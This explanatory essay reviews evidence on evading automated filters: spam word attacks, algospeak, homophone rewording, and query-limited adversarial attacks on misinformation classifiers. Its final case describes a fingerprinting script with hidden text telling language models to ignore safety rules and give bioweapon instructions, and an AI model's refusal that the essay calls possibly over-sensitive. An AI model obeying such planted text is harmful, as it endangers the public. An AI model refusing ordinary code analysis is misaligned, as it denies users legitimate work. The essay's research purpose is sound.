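A word that is 20 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail adds log 20, or about 3.0, to a message's spam score. Misspelling the word removes that contribution until the filter has learned from enough messages containing the misspelling. After that, the misspelling itself counts as evidence of spam.

A sender could also keep the suspicious word and add words typical of legitimate mail. If each added word is twice as common in legitimate mail as in spam, it contributes −0.69, and five of them outweigh the 3.0. Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* describes this as one of spammers' most common techniques. It adds tokens rather than substituting them, but it lowers the same score.

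The added words have to be well chosen, because random or very common words occur about equally often in spam and legitimate mail and so barely change the filter's score. According to Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006), Lowd and Meek found that adding such words was ineffective against a naive Bayes filter when the sender got no feedback from it. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (2004) notes that letter substitution and random text had "yet to work strongly" against statistical filtering. Spammers used these tricks anyway, but sending a message costs almost nothing, so a trick's popularity is poor evidence that it works.

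### Words that social media users replace

Users of TikTok and similar sites often replace words that they expect moderation to penalise, a practice known as algospeak. For example, they write "unalive" for "dead". The best-known study of algospeak, by Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), collected 70 examples by interviewing people who post on TikTok, according to *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026).

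Other studies record what users do or say they do. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) includes a questionnaire on which replacement techniques users have tried. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) describes how creators replace words to reduce flagging and can lose income when the platform suppresses their posts. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) reports that disguised spelling became more pronounced after the coronavirus appeared.

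This is good evidence that users replace words and believe this works, but it doesn't show that a replacement changed a moderation decision. A post that stayed up might have stayed up with the original word too.

*Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) compared altered and unaltered copies of previously censored posts on the live Chinese site. Copies reworded with homophones stayed up three times as long as unaltered ones, but the site eventually removed both at the same rate. The rewording therefore seems to have delayed removal without making it less likely. The site relied on keyword matching and human censors, so the result is weak evidence about language models.

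Fillies and colleagues tested language models directly, but in a simulation. They wrote 20 false statements about COVID-19 and replaced one to five words in each, using seven kinds of replacement, which gave 700 altered statements. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, judged whether each statement was misinformation. In a separate test, the models tried to recover the original words. Detection fell significantly as more words were replaced in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and kind of replacement.

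The second test makes this result less impressive. When the researchers used unrelated code words, GPT-4o-mini missed half of the statements after about 2.7 replacements (an appendix table gives 3.7). But after a single replacement, it could recover the original word only about 40% of the time. A statement with three key words replaced by unrelated ones may no longer make the false claim, in which case the model is right not to flag it. When the researchers altered spellings instead, GPT-4o-mini recovered most of the words and still flagged more than 80% of the statements after five changes.

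Fillies and colleagues report that some other replacements reduced detection more than they reduced recovery of the exact word, which is what an evader wants. However, the study had no human readers. Followers who share a slang could understand a code word that a model can't, and recovering the exact word is a stricter test than getting the gist.

### Tests on misinformation detectors

Researchers have built more realistic tests for classifiers that flag misinformation. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (2023) introduced a common framework for them, called BODEGA. In 2024, six teams used it to compete in a shared task, which Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, describe. The teams attacked three classifiers on five tasks, such as recognising propaganda and checking claims against Wikipedia. The ranking multiplied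 three numbers for each text:

score = decision changed (0 or 1) × similarity of meaning × similarity of spelling

A program calculated both similarities. The organisers also had people judge 100 successful attacks from each team, all on fact-checking and against a RoBERTa classifier trained to resist attacks. The last column below is the product of the two before it, and estimates how often a team changed the classifier's decision while keeping the text's meaning.

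| Team | Main type of change | Decisions changed (%) | Meaning kept, according to people (%) | Both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Words | 100 | 11 | 11 |
| TextTrojaners | Words | 100 | 7 | 7 |
| Palöri | Words | 100 | 14 | 14 |
| TurQUaz | Characters and word breaks | 100 | 62 | 62 |
| MMU_NLP | Words and characters | 68 | 96 | 65 |
| SINAI | Lookalike characters | 50 | 99 | 50 |

OpenFact came first in the overall automatic ranking and SINAI came last, but on this task people accepted nearly all of SINAI's texts and few of OpenFact's. OpenFact's texts had an average meaning score of 0.82 out of 1. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) acknowledges a large discrepancy and reports that only about 15% of the changes the team examined fully preserved the meaning.

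As the earlier results for BeamAttack, TextTrojaners' method, suggested, fact-checking systems are especially hard to attack with word swaps, because changing one word can change the claim. Lookalike characters avoid this problem because the reader sees almost the same text while the model receives different tokens, as it does with a misspelling.

The hardened classifier gave limited protection against new attacks. It was trained on texts altered by BERT-Attack, which then changed only 32% of its decisions on propaganda, compared with 70% for an ordinary BERT classifier. TextTrojaners, a new attack, still changed 97% of its decisions, compared with 99% for the ordinary classifier. These word swaps may have changed the meaning as often as the swaps that people judged, so the figures don't measure how many of the new decisions were errors.

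The winning methods also used far more queries than a real platform would probably allow. Against the hardened classifier, TextTrojaners needed an average of 15,458 queries per Twitter thread in the rumour task.

*Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) limits the attacker to 50 queries per text because platforms restrict how often users can post. Platforms don't publish these limits, but the paper cites estimates of 10 to 100 posts a day. In the attack, called TREPAT, a language model rewords each fragment of the text. The program splits each rewording into small changes, such as "discontent" to "unease", and combines the ones that most lower the classifier's confidence. A simpler version submits the rewordings whole.

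The table shows the percentage of decisions changed for a BERT classifier. The figures without a limit come from the shared task.

| Task | Average length (words) | BERT-Attack, no limit | BERT-Attack, 50 queries | TREPAT, small changes, 50 queries | TREPAT, whole rewordings, 50 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 24 | 70 | 35 | 39 | 56 |
| Fact-checking | 41 | 77 | 31 | 44 | 64 |
| Rumours | 320 | 44 | 5 | 14 | 17 |
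| Biased news | 709 | 96 | 0 | 19 | 30 |

A query limit cut BERT-Attack's success rate on news articles from 96% to zero. The attack uses one query per word to rank the words, so it reaches the limit before it has changed any. A success rate measured in a laboratory without a query limit can therefore greatly overstate what an attacker could do to a live service.

Two linguists compared 350 pairs of successful attacks without knowing which method had produced each text. When they had a preference, they chose TREPAT over the older method for preserving meaning in 64% to 75% of cases, depending on the task. The results for naturalness were closer, and the older methods did better on fact-checking. Because these judgements are relative, TREPAT's text could be the better of two bad ones, and the share of its successful attacks that preserved meaning remains unknown.

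TREPAT still has an important advantage over a real attacker because it uses the classifier's probabilities, while a user normally learns only whether the platform accepted a post. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion kept this advantage on purpose, so that companies could use the tool on their own classifiers but outsiders couldn't easily use it against them.

### A script with function names about poisons

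In a case from October 2026, someone apparently tried to stop a language model from reading code. In *Why Is This Fingerprinting Script Creating Bioweapons?*, the researcher veritas (2026) describes collecting browser-fingerprinting scripts from 10,000 websites. These scripts make a browser draw an image and then read back the pixels, which can differ slightly between browsers and so help tell them apart. One script contained functions whose names referred to lethal doses, including the dose of ricin for a water supply.

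The researcher asked Astra, an OpenAI model, to make the disguised code readable, and explained that the names in it seemed intended to mislead language models. Astra refused, citing safety risks around biological research. A second attempt with a setting called Daybreak Blue was also blocked. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, complied with the same request.

As in the renaming experiments, a function can be renamed without changing what the program does. If the names caused the refusal, Astra was over-sensitive, reacting to them instead of the code's behaviour.

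But the case doesn't establish that the names caused the refusal. The same file contained text in invisible characters, with commands to ignore all safety rules and give instructions for biological weapons, among other things. That text could explain a refusal on biological grounds just as well. The file also included code that veritas thought was malicious, which might have led a cautious model to decline, though the code would run only outside a browser and with a particular setting switched on.

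An experimenter could separate these causes by removing the hidden text and giving the functions neutral names, then restoring one at a time and repeating each request several times. Veritas reports no such test. GLM-5.3's compliance doesn't identify the cause either, since the model may have recognised the names as decoys or had weaker safeguards.

The purpose of the names is also an inference, which veritas drew from the file rather than from anything the file's makers had said. It is plausible because the hidden text has no obvious use in fingerprinting and also mentions subjects censored in China, which might make a Chinese model refuse.

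### Why field evidence is thin

The examples that moderators collect are mostly substitutions that failed, because an altered post that passes the filter and draws no complaints looks like any other post. Users can see which of their altered posts stayed up, but not whether those posts would have stayed up unaltered. Suppose a site removes 5% of posts that contain a certain word. A user who replaces the word in 20 posts and loses one of them has got the result to expect if the replacement did nothing.

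A proper comparison would need about 900 posts of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the removal rate from 5% to 2.5%. The accounts posting them would also have to be similar, since a platform may consider a user's history or complaints from readers.

Companies update their systems without announcing it, so the filter may change during the experiment. A difference between the results for this month's posts and last month's could then come from the update. The same uncertainty applies to any single report about a commercial model, including the one about Astra.

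Outsiders often don't know the original wording. A researcher who finds an unusual word in a post can't tell whether the writer chose it to avoid a filter or because friends use it, and slang that began as evasion can become ordinary speech. Only the makers of the fingerprinting script know whether its functions ever had other names, and what those names were.

Przybyła, McGill and Saggion argue that testing live platforms' filters with misinformation would break the services' terms, be illegal in most countries and risk spreading falsehoods if it succeeded. A platform could avoid most of these problems by running its own classifier privately on two versions of the same post. It would know which version of the classifier it had used and could see the score as well as the decision, but it would still need people to judge whether the two posts meant the same thing.
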